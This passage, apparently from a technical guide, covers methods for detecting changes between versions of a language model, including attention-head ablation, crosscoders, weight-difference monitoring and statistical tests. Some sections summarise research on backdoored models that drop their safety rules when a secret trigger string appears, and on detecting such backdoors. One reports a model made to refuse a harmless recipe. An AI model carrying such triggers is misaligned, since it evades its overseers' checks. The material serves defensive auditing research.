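The results for connections are less clear. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. Only Llama passed the threshold, and the other two fell in the ambiguous range. The result also depends on the number of connections compared. The overlap was 0.67 in all three families for the top ten, but no higher than 0.47 in any of them for the top thousand.

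Pandere and colleagues compare these results with two earlier studies of fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning strengthened a model's existing mechanism for tracking entities in a text, without replacing it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on arithmetic kept the important components but changed the connections between them. The overlap of heads fits both studies. The changes to the connections in Qwen and Gemma are closer to the arithmetic result, but too small to count as rewiring.

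Ablation gives the best evidence that these heads affect the choice. The table shows how replacing the outputs of five heads with their averages affected the reliance rate.

| Model | Reliance before | Change, five context heads | Average change, five random late heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 67.5% | −31 points | 0 |
| Llama, tuned | 26.3% | −10 points | −1 |
| Qwen, base | 64.5% | −41 points | −3 |
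| Qwen, tuned | 22.0% | −12 points | +2 |
| Gemma, base | 87.0% | −83 points | 0 |
| Gemma, tuned | 36.9% | −34 points | 0 |

The changes are smaller in the tuned models mainly because those models relied less on the prompt to begin with. Suppressing the context heads removed 95% of base Gemma's reliance and 92% of tuned Gemma's. The figures were 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 46% and 38% for Llama. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, also found that turning off 2% to 4% of a model's heads reduced a related effect, the model's tendency to favour sentences from the prompt, without hurting its performance.

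Pandere and colleagues tried six interventions on each of the six models, and all 36 moved reliance in the direction they had predicted. They put the probability of this by chance at about $2^{-36}$, but that assumes the 36 tests are independent. Replacing heads with zero and replacing them with their average are nearly the same test, so the comparison with random heads is more convincing. Memory heads had weaker effects. Suppressing them raised reliance by 4 to 25 points, and in Llama the rise was no larger than the rise from some random sets of heads.

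It is less clear how tuning reweighted the heads. The researchers scored each head from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head, and the average score moved by less than 0.05 in every family. Shifts this small do not obviously explain a 40-point fall in reliance. The score is a ratio of a head's two effects, so it would not reflect a change in the head's overall strength.

For the parcel company, this means that comparing lists of important heads is a poor way to detect a change in how the model weighs evidence. Tuned Gemma shared nine of its top ten context heads with the base model, but followed the terse statement less than half as often.

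### How reliance changes during training

Two papers from late 2024 had already described weaker use of the prompt after instruction tuning, and both treated it as damage. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested how well eight open models and their base versions could retrieve a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Most of the models made more errors after tuning.

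The errors depended on the chat template. Without it, the tuned models recovered, and some did better than their base versions. Llama 2 13B Chat retrieved 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. Tuning had therefore left the ability in place, much as the small networks in the previous section kept information that their decisions no longer used. With the template, the models also paid less attention to the user's text. Increasing that attention by hand partly restored retrieval, but slightly reduced performance on a harder task that combined reading with arithmetic.

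The hidden sentence in this experiment did not contradict a stored fact, so the experiment tested retrieval rather than conflict. Still, the parcel company should test the assistant with the template the company uses, and ask an identification question to check that the assistant hasn't overlooked the Sunday notice.

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how much models relied on the prompt rather than stored knowledge during instruction tuning. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction datasets. At intervals, they tested the models on standard benchmarks and on prompts that conflicted with stored knowledge, such as an instruction to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". In Llama 2, reliance on the prompt rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while the average benchmark score kept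 rising. If a company approved the model when its reliance on the prompt peaked and then trained it further, the benchmark scores would show only an improvement.

The researchers tested several explanations for the fall in the model's reliance on the prompt. Removing training examples that mentioned countries or capitals didn't prevent the fall on questions about capitals, so the model had not simply memorised more of the tested facts. Keeping only the examples with a passage or other input didn't prevent it either. But when they removed the quarter of the examples whose answers the model could best predict without the input, reliance on the prompt barely fell.

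Their explanation depends on a difference between two kinds of training example. In one, the passage is about someone called Emmy who loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument she played. The model has no stored knowledge of Emmy, so it needs the passage. In the other, the passage is about Einstein, and the model can answer from the passage or from stored knowledge.

In a simplified one-layer model, the score of the correct answer is roughly

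$$z = \alpha v_c + (1-\alpha)v_s$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the passage, $v_c$ is the support that the passage gives the answer, and $v_s$ is the support that the person's name gives it through stored knowledge. Suppose that $v_c = 10$ and $v_s = 0$ for Emmy, while $v_c = 2$ and $v_s = 4$ for Einstein, and that the only other answer always scores 0. The model's probability of error is then $1/(1+e^z)$. Training pushes $\alpha$ up or down in proportion to this error times $v_c - v_s$:

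| Attention on the passage | Push from Emmy | Push from Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.19 | −0.05 |
| 80% | +0.003 | −0.17 |

At first the model often gets the Emmy question wrong, so training strongly increases attention to the passage. Once the model answers that question almost perfectly, the Einstein example has more influence on training and moves attention back towards stored knowledge. Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a one-layer transformer under certain assumptions. Average attention to the passage also rose and then fell in Llama 2, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this proves the cause in a full-sized model.

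The mix of training examples also mattered in Lee (2025), which reports that models trained on examples with supporting text attend to such text more and rely less on stored knowledge. But Goyal and colleagues found that supporting text alone did not prevent a model's reliance on passages that named false capital cities from rising and then falling during training. They fine-tuned the model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. Reliance did not fall when they first removed the quarter of the examples that the model could most easily answer without the passage.

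Of these experiments, the SQuAD one most resembles an update for a single task, but it does not compare models at equal accuracy because accuracy on SQuAD rose during training. The comparisons of released base and tuned models did not match the two versions on accuracy either. Goyal and colleagues do show that a model can score well while relying much less on the prompt than it did before. A company could test for this at equal accuracy by saving several versions during fine-tuning and comparing how much those with the same score rely on the prompt.

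A possible remedy is to add training examples whose passages contradict stored facts. When Goyal and colleagues added such examples, equal to 10% of one dataset, the model relied more on the passage for similar questions about biographies, but not for the altered quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, probably because SQuAD's passages agree with the facts.

### Wording, evidence and task

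In later tests, tuning lowered reliance in some models and raised it in others. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on the dataset from which Pandere and colleagues drew their prompts. In Mistral's Ministral-3 family, instruction tuning raised the share of answers from stored knowledge by an average of 20.9 points. In Qwen3, post-training lowered that share by 12.7 points, so those models followed false statements in the prompt more often than their base versions did.

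That seems to contradict the fall in reliance that Pandere and colleagues found in Qwen2.5. The models come from different generations, but the form of the prompt may also matter. Fouilhé and colleagues followed the false statement with a question, such as "What is the capital of Poland?", while Pandere and colleagues repeated the beginning of the statement for the model to complete. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the post-trained Qwen3-14B never chose the stored capital when asked a question, but it did so 71% of the time when given an unfinished sentence, and 95% when that sentence began with "Of course". A shift measured with one wording may therefore disappear or reverse with another.

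The way a prompt words a false fact also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed false facts in 19 ways and tested 18 base and tuned models. They counted a model as persuaded only if it accepted the false fact and rejected the true one. Tuned models tended to accept fewer false facts than base models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were especially persuasive, while hedged statements and reports of what someone's brother believed were not.

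Differences in the evidence shown to models may also explain why two earlier studies disagree. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues measured how much models over-relied on memorised facts. Jeripity Venkata notes in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) that these models kept the stored answer about 47% of the time, whereas models in a later study by Xie and colleagues followed the text about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues replaced names in existing passages, which can leave the rest of a passage inconsistent with the new name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a coherent passage made every model they tested rely more on the passage, by a median of 19 points.

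Jeripity Venkata also tested whether a model is harder to sway after it has given its own answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a contradicting statement 99.1% of the time when it saw only the statement and the question, but 85.1% of the time when it had answered first. In all five models tested, facts about popular subjects were harder to override in this setting, probably because they appeared more often in the training data. The experiment used 450 factual questions from a single dataset, so it is unclear how far these results extend to other kinds of conflict.

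When a passage in the prompt contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the correct answer can depend on the task. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models the same conflicts with different instructions. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible passage, and 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it. When told to rely only on the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. The same model therefore relied too much on the prompt in the first task and too little in the second.

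### Less trust or better judgment

Pandere and colleagues interpret the lower reliance as well-calibrated scepticism, because the statements were false and unsupported. Goyal and colleagues treat a similar drop in reliance as a failure, because users often supply information newer than the model's training data or specific to their task. Both interpretations can be right. As with the impossible statistics in the workplace threads, deciding between them requires a test that includes good and bad information.

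Suppose the parcel company writes some notices that are true but too recent for the assistant to have learned, and others that are false. It measures how often each version follows them:

| Version | Follows true notices | Follows false notices |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 80% | 70% |
| Changed version, less trusting | 40% | 30% |
| Changed version, better judgment | 75% | 30% |

Both changed versions follow 30% of the false notices, but one now also ignores most true notices, perhaps including the one about Sunday deliveries.

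The results with coherent passages suggest that tuning made the models less likely to accept claims presented in a particular way, rather than teaching them to recognise false claims in general. If the tuned models had checked the claim about Messi against their stored knowledge, they should not have accepted a longer version of it nearly every time. Tuning therefore seems to offer some protection against a false one-line statement but little against a well-written false document.

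Pandere and colleagues suggest that adding supporting detail to short but correct information can keep tuned models from ignoring it. The parcel company could add a start date and the carrier's announcement to its Sunday notice. It could also tell the assistant which source to follow. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, five models followed the document almost every time when instructed to use only the document, and 6% to 71% of the time when instructed to use their own knowledge. But an instruction to follow the file would also make the assistant accept false notices, so the company would have to check notices before adding them.

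## Searching for changes without naming a cue in advance

The parcel company could test the Sunday notice because it knew the notice contradicted an older fact. A matched contrast measures only the effect of a cue that someone thought to change. If fine-tuning taught the assistant to distrust customers who write in capital letters, nobody would have a reason to test for that.

Researchers have also developed open-ended searches, which compare two versions of a model without starting from a particular cue:

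| Search | What it compares | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | How much each part of the input affects each version's output | Scores or probabilities for edited inputs | Cues that don't match a listed part of the input |
| Internal activations | What each version computes from the same texts | Both versions' parameters and many texts | A feature that stays the same but affects the answer differently |
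| Parameters | The numbers that training or compression changed | Both versions' parameters | Small changes spread across the network, and any effect of longer inputs |
| The model's own account | What each version writes about itself or its reasoning | Answers only | Anything the model can't report |

These searches have found behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning, such as false beliefs and responses to secret trigger phrases. They are less suited to finding a change in how heavily a model weighs a cue it already used. None of the studies below looked for such a change between two versions of a language model with equal accuracy.

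### Comparing feature attributions

A feature attribution estimates how much one part of an input contributed to a model's output. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, calculate it by replacing one feature with a neutral baseline value and recording how far the model's score falls. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a feature $j$,

$$\phi_{f,j}(x) = f(x) - f(x_{-j}), \qquad \Delta\phi_j(x) = \phi_{B,j}(x) - \phi_{A,j}(x)$$

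Here $x_{-j}$ is the input with feature $j$ at its baseline, $A$ is the reference version and $B$ is the changed version.

Suppose the score is the log-odds of "delivered". Let $L$ be 1 if the driver's log records a delivery, −1 if it records a failed one and 0 if there is no log entry, and define $C$ the same way for the customer's report. The reference version's score is $2L + C$ and the changed version's is $L + 2C$. The attributions below are listed with the log first and the report second.

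| File | Reference score | Changed score | Reference attributions | Changed attributions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report a delivery | 3 | 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | −1, +1 |
| Only the log does | 1 | −1 | 2, −1 | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

In the first file, both versions give the same answer with the same confidence, so comparing their answers or probabilities would show no difference. The attributions differ because the software calculates them by removing one source at a time, a crude matched contrast that it repeats for every feature.

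Hemmat and Fatemi compared 45 pairs of small classifiers, such as random forests and support vector machines, on three datasets with 13 to 64 features. The two models in each pair had different settings. The study measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' shares of attribution across the features, which is 0 if the shares are identical. It also measured the correlation across cases between the total change in attributions and the change in the score.

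Some pairs differed a lot. The largest divergence, 0.357, came from allowing deeper decision trees in one kind of model on breast tumour data. In five other pairs, the ten most important features were identical and the attributions accounted exactly for the change in score. Those five are weak evidence that the method ignores harmless changes, because their settings should produce practically the same model. In three of them, the only difference was how the software searched for similar cases.

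The paper suggests investigating an update if its divergence exceeds 0.15, or if the attributions change substantially but the correlation is below 0.2. It offers these limits only as starting points for small tables of data. In the parcel example, the two sources exchanged their weights completely, yet the divergence is about 0.06 with natural logarithms or 0.08 with base 2, both below the 0.15 limit. The correlation is undefined because the total change in attributions is the same in both files, at 2. The correlation can also be high when the change is minor. It was 0.96 for one pair of support vector machines that differed only in a setting the paper elsewhere calls cosmetic.

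To apply the method to a language model, the company must decide what counts as a feature. Testing every token in a 4,000-token file takes 4,000 extra runs per version. The company could remove whole sentences instead, but removing one sentence would not isolate the effect of a habit that runs through all of them, such as writing in capitals. Attribution can therefore find changes only among the features that someone chose to list.

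### Changed cases, rival methods and shared credit

Research on explanation shift sounds similar, but it compares one fixed model's behaviour on different sets of cases. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) defines explanation shift as a statistical comparison between how a model's predictions are explained on training data and on new data. This is useful when the correct answers for new cases are not yet known, and the thesis reports that it detects changes in a model's behaviour more sensitively than comparing the data directly.

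A change in the input files can look like a change in how the model weighs evidence. If a third of the new parcel files have no log entry, the log's average attribution in the reference version falls in size from 2 to 1.33, although its weight is still 2. A company that compared last year's attributions from the old version with this year's from the new one could mistake the effect of missing logs for an effect of the update. Running both versions on the same stored files prevents this.

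Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same model. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) compared two methods on models that were trained once and then tested on altered data. TreeSHAP assigns each feature its average contribution across all combinations of the other features. The other trains a simple decision tree to imitate the model and examines which features the tree uses.

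Adding noise to the data barely changed the performance of a random forest trained on a survey of consumer spending. TreeSHAP's top five features and their order stayed the same, but only two of the imitation tree's top five remained. Zafar and colleagues regard the change in the tree's ranking as a warning that TreeSHAP failed to give. But the forest itself had not changed, so TreeSHAP may have described it more accurately. Their combined system raised an alarm in all 22 settings they tested, and they acknowledge that they still need to examine its false alarms.

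In another of their experiments, two methods would have led an investigator to different conclusions about age. They altered age and race in data on criminal defendants, which raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. The imitation tree's top five features included age before the alteration but not after it, while TreeSHAP's top five never included age.

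Correlated cues cause a further problem, because a method can divide the credit between them without regard to how the model uses them. Suppose the log and the report agree in every file, and half of the files record a delivery. Some methods fill in a missing source with whatever usually accompanies the other. Before either source is known, the expected score is 0. The log alone raises it to 3, because the report presumably agrees, and adding the report then changes nothing. Averaging the log's contribution over the two possible orders gives

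$$\phi_{\text{log}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 3) = 1.5$$

The report also gets an attribution of 1.5. Both versions of the assistant have the same attributions, so the difference is zero even though the weights have been swapped.

Filling in the missing source independently of the other recovers the true weights of 2 and 1, but it uses combinations the model may rarely have been given. Mougan Navarro describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Being true to the model is better for detecting a change in it.

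Removing one feature at a time has a similar weakness. If the assistant answers "delivered" whenever at least one source reports a delivery, and two sources do, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so both appear irrelevant. Hemmat and Fatemi therefore also remove the two most important features together.

### Finding features in the activations

Instead of listing parts of the input, an investigator can let software learn features from the two versions' activations. A crosscoder does this by describing both versions with one long list of features. The investigator runs both versions on the same text and saves a pair of activations, $a$ from the reference version and $b$ from the changed one. The crosscoder turns the pair into feature strengths $z_i$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds each activation:

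$$a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i^{\text{ref}}, \qquad b \approx \sum_i z_i d_i^{\text{chg}}$$

Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each version, which describe what the feature adds to that version's activations. Training adjusts the crosscoder until it rebuilds both activations well. The investigator then compares the lengths of the two vectors:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chg}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{ref}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chg}}\rVert}$$

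If both vectors have length 2, the ratio is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If the lengths are 0.1 and 1.9, the ratio is 0.95, so the feature is almost specific to the changed version. To find out what a feature represents, the investigator reads the texts that activate it most strongly.

The ratio compares how strongly the two versions represent a feature, not how much their answers depend on it. If both versions represent the better track record equally strongly but only one uses it, the ratio is 0.5 and the search misses the change. The search can also flag a change that has no effect on the answers. If training only shrinks a feature to a tenth of its size and later layers compensate, the ratio is 0.09 even though the answers stay the same.

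Ordinary crosscoders also tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A small, rare change contributes little to the error in rebuilding the activations, so the crosscoder spends its limited number of active features on what the versions share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training in three ways:

- They reserved 80% of the features for differences between the versions.
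- They added a penalty for failing to predict $b - a$ from those features alone.
- They had each version answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both versions on all the answers, so that the texts would contain traces of the fine-tuning.

They tested the method on ten models with planted changes. Two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice on a narrow topic. The researchers examined the three features with the highest ratios in each model. In all ten models, at least one of these features was connected to the planted change, while older crosscoders found such a feature in four to six.

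An AI judge with no information about the fine-tuning then tried to infer it from example texts and steered replies. It scored about as well as an earlier method in which an AI agent questions the model repeatedly, except on the preference for cats, where the agent did better.

Finding a feature specific to one version doesn't show that it affects behaviour, so Kassem and colleagues also tested features by steering. They added a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model was writing. One model had learned false facts about baking. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, its original version correctly disagreed, but it endorsed the claim when the feature was added. In most of the ten cases, only the highest-ranked of the three features affected behaviour. Steering towards the preference for cats had weak and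 inconsistent effects on general questions.

Steering also shows that calling a feature "specific" to the changed model can be misleading. Adding the feature for harmful advice to the original model made it give such advice too, so it could already respond to that direction even though it didn't normally use it.

As a control, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the ratios were between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences. This is the easiest possible control. A harder one would compare a model with a copy that developers had fine-tuned or quantised without affecting its behaviour.

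False leads were common in a comparison of unrelated models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Their crosscoder gives each model a set of features that the other model can't use. On artificial data with known differences, their crosscoder found more of the real differences than standard crosscoders but usually produced more false ones. Some of the false differences were concepts that both models shared but the crosscoder assigned to only one, and others matched no concept at all.

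In the real models, most features that the crosscoder marked as specific did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across three training runs with different random seeds. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen in all three runs, but a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama in only two.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's search found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They recommend using the method to find candidates and then verifying them. They also report that in preliminary tests the method worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, a comparison closer to the parcel company's problem.

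The way a crosscoder keeps most feature strengths at zero can also create false features. According to Kassem and colleagues, earlier work found that one common penalty can shrink decoder vectors and split a shared concept between the models. A feature can then look specific to one version even though both use the concept. Kassem and colleagues avoided this penalty by keeping only the strongest features in each batch of data, as did Jiralerspong and Bricken.

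### Reading the difference in parameters

Activations reveal a change only if the texts include something that triggers it. Comparing parameters needs no texts. If $W_{\text{ref}}$ and $W_{\text{chg}}$ are the same layer's parameters in the two versions, the update changes the layer's output for an activation $a$ by $\Delta W a$, where

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{chg}} - W_{\text{ref}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

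The singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of separate parts. Part $i$ multiplies the activation's component along the input direction $v_i$ by the strength $\sigma_i$ and moves the output by that amount along $u_i$. If the first two strengths are 3 and 0.1, and an activation has a component of 2 along each input direction, the first part moves the output by 6 and the second by 0.2.

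In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compared the weights of fine-tuned models with those of their base models and found that the strongest directions in the difference often correspond to behaviour learned in fine-tuning. They took the top 20 directions from two parameter matrices in every layer. As the model processes ordinary inputs, their method records how closely its activations align with each direction and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

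Researchers tested the method on models with a backdoor, which drop their safety rules when a secret string appears in the prompt. These models give the string enormous weight as a cue, but a benchmark that never contains the string cannot reveal this. In nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the uses of the string when it first appeared, with false alarms on less than 1% of harmless inputs. On three models that developers had trained to forget a topic, it detected 36% to 95% of questions on that topic.

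This kind of monitoring discovers a cue only when someone uses it. Its mathematical guarantee is also weak until it has seen many ordinary inputs. With $t$ monitored directions, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate after about $n$ ordinary inputs is roughly $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers would have 1,280 directions, so the company would need about 256,000 inputs to guarantee a rate below 1%, although the measured rates were already that low.

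Zhong and Raghunathan also examined released models in which nobody had planted changes for the test. In versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, they found signs that developers had emphasised mathematical problems, emojis and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed some of the resulting changes in behaviour and found related examples in OLMo's public training data. However, these changes concern topics and styles rather than how a model weighs evidence. The strongest direction in the parcel assistant's update might reflect a more polite tone, while a much weaker direction changed how much weight the assistant gives the log.

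Quantisation is probably harder to study this way, because it changes almost every parameter slightly and the rounding errors may not form a few strong directions. In the earlier panda preference experiment, rearranging the errors without changing their size could strengthen or weaken the preference.

An investigator can also train a model to describe its own parameter changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up a particular topic whenever a secret code appeared in the prompt. They used 4,660 copies to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that makes a copy answer the question "What topic were you trained on?". They added the adapter to the other 100 copies, whose topics were not used in training it.

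Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-4B, including those for a second adapter trained on copies with knowledge of invented news stories.

| Method | Hidden topics | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter worked well on the kind of change it was trained on and hardly at all on the other. The topic adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the secret code, scoring 4.66, so it had not just learned to recognise that kind of code.

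Adapters trained to report the code itself failed on all 100 test copies in each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be harder than producing the behaviour. This limits the method's use for the parcel company, which needs to know which cue changes the assistant's answers.

### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to search is to read the reasoning that the assistant writes before its answer. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what affected the answer. To test this, the company could swap the track records in 100 files and compare the assistant's answers to each original file and its swapped version. Suppose the answer changes in 50 of these pairs, and the reasoning mentions the records in only 20 of those 50. Apart from random variation between runs, the records must have affected all 50 answers, so the reasoning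 left out a decisive cue in 60% of them. If the reasoning mentions the records at the same 40% rate in pairs where the answer didn't change, a mention is not evidence that the records mattered.

A model's reasoning can also mention a cue but misrepresent its influence. In the workplace thread about customer retention, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate largely followed the source with the suspicious interval, but a company that read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the source had little influence.

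In other tasks, written reasoning can be closely tied to the answer. In the coin-toss experiments, models that miscounted usually based their answers on the wrong count, so the written numbers appear to have been part of the calculation. The company should check how closely the two are tied in its own task, because an update may change how the assistant explains itself without changing its decisions, or the reverse.

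The company might also ask the assistant directly whether it has changed. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested this for quantisation in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, named after a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairments. They asked four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantised and how many bits their parameters had. The models ran at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

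The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit ones. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B more often reported being quantised, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The results depended heavily on the quantisation method. Showing the models text they had written didn't consistently help.

A linear probe on the models' activations nevertheless identified their precision with nearly 100% accuracy right after the first quantised layer, compared with 33% for guessing. Izawa and colleagues also fed the models' written responses into the 16-bit version and trained a probe on the resulting activations. That probe's accuracy stayed just below 40%, so the text itself contained little trace of quantisation.

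They next trained one adapter to report the number of bits at all three precisions of a model. It reached 100% accuracy on the quantisation method used in training, even with new wordings of the question. With other methods, it labelled every 8-bit model as 16-bit. Its accuracy also dropped sharply when the method stayed the same but a different number of parameters shared each rounding scale. Training on two methods did not solve the problem, so the adapter had learned to recognise particular patterns of rounding errors rather than quantisation in general.

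Even a reliable answer about quantisation would not show whether the model weighs evidence differently, because almost any change to the parameters leaves some trace in the activations, even if it has no effect on decisions.

### From a candidate to a test

An open-ended search examines so many differences that some will look large by chance. If the company compared 20,000 features and flagged the most extreme 1%, it would have 200 candidates even if nothing important had changed. It can reduce false leads by searching half of its files and checking the candidates on the other half, but a difference that reappears may still have no effect on the model's decisions.

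Each cue that a search suggests needs to be tested by changing that cue alone. If a search suggests that the assistant now responds to capital letters, the company can write pairs of complaints that differ only in capitalisation and run both versions of the assistant on them. Suppose capitals lower the share of disputes decided for the customer by 2 percentage points in the reference version and 15 in the updated one. The update has increased the effect of capitals by 13 points in those files. If the effect is 2 points in both versions, the search found a difference that doesn't affect these decisions.

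If a feature in the activations doesn't correspond to an obvious part of the file, the company can strengthen or remove the feature and measure how the verdicts change. As a control, it should also make a random change of the same size to the activations. Changing activations directly may activate unusual pathways, so the strongest confirmation is to also find an ordinary edit to the file that activates the feature and changes the verdict.

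## Testing whether a deployed model has changed

In the last example, capital letters had an effect of 2 points before the update and 15 after it. If the company tested only a few pairs of complaints, that gap could be chance. The company also has to know what kind of change it is testing for, because "the assistant has changed" can mean three things, each with its own test:

| Claim | What to compare | Test |
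|---|---|---|
| The outputs differ | Answers or token probabilities on the same inputs | Two-sample test |
| The accuracy differs | Right and wrong answers on the same benchmark | McNemar's test |
| A cue's influence differs | The cue's effect in each version, on the same scenarios | Difference between the effects |

Outsiders can now detect changed outputs for a few dollars a year or less, but their tests don't identify the cue behind a change. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described a 2025 change that their evaluations missed, and neither reported measuring how much any cue influenced its model.

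### Flips in two directions

McNemar's test compares two accuracies using only the items that flipped. Let $n_{10}$ be the number of items that only the reference version gets right, and $n_{01}$ the number that only the changed version gets right. If the versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so the two counts should be similar. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

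and with enough flips it exceeds 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time.

In the earlier case, the assistant switched from the driver's log to the customer's report, and the two sources made independent errors. Out of a thousand answers, 90 went from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, so McNemar's statistic is 0 and the test gives no significant result, although 180 answers changed. That is correct for a test of accuracy, because both versions scored 90%. If 120 of the 180 changed answers had gone one way and 60 the other, the statistic would be 60²/180 = 20, which is strong evidence of a change in accuracy.

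The company can apply the same formula to the flips sorted by which source the new answer matches. All 180 flips happened where the sources disagreed, and all moved from the log's answer to the customer's, so the counts are 180 and 0 and the statistic is 180. This requires no further testing if the company has recorded what each source reported. But if the log recorded a delivery in nearly all of those disputes, a new version that had become generally more likely to answer "not delivered" would produce the same flips. To rule that out, the company has to change a cue and run both versions again.

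### The difference between two effects

For the third claim, the right quantity is the cue's effect in the changed version minus its effect in the reference version, on the same scenarios:

$$D = \Delta_{\text{changed}} - \Delta_{\text{reference}}$$

If swapping the track records moves the reference version's choices by 50 points and the changed version's by 20, $D$ is −30 points. A general tendency to choose one answer largely cancels out in each swap effect, and so also in $D$.

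A test for change should use the difference between the two versions' effects, rather than compare whether each effect is significant on its own. Suppose a cue's effect is 12 points in the reference version and 8 in the changed one, each with a standard error of 5 points. The first effect is statistically significant (12/5 = 2.4, above the usual 1.96) and the second is not (8/5 = 1.6). But the difference is only 4 points, with a standard error of about 7 if the two estimates are independent, so there is hardly any evidence that the update changed the cue's influence, let alone removed it.

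### How many scenarios the company needs

In each scenario, the effect is 1 if the assistant moves towards the better source after the swap, −1 if it moves away and 0 if its answer stays the same. If it moves towards the better source in half of the scenarios and stays put in the rest, the average effect is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. The number of scenarios needed to detect a change of size $\delta$ is about

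$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two versions' effects in a scenario. If each version's effect has a variance of 0.25 and the two are independent, $\sigma_D^2$ is 0.5. To detect a change of 10 points, the company needs 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392 scenarios. Both versions answer once for each of the two files in a scenario, so the test requires 1,568 answers.

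Detecting a change of 5 points would take four times as many scenarios. However, two versions of one model will often respond alike to the same scenario, which reduces the number needed. If the correlation between their effects is 0.5, $\sigma_D^2$ falls to 0.25 and 196 scenarios are enough to detect a change of 10 points. The company can estimate this correlation from a pilot.

### Variation in an unchanged model

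An unchanged model can give different answers to the same input. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the probabilities themselves vary a little. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, attribute the variation in probabilities to other requests processed in the same batch and to differences between the machines that handle successive requests. They sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks, and the probabilities for the first token of its reply fluctuated around an average.

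The company therefore needs to measure the noise floor, which is how much $D$ varies when the model has not changed. It can run the reference version on all the scenarios several times and calculate $D$ between pairs of runs. If these values range from −4 to 4 points, a difference of 3 points after an update is no reason for concern.

Testers who don't know how much a model's results normally vary between runs can mistake ordinary variation for an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several Claude models on programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign of unannounced infrastructure changes, but variation between runs could also explain it.

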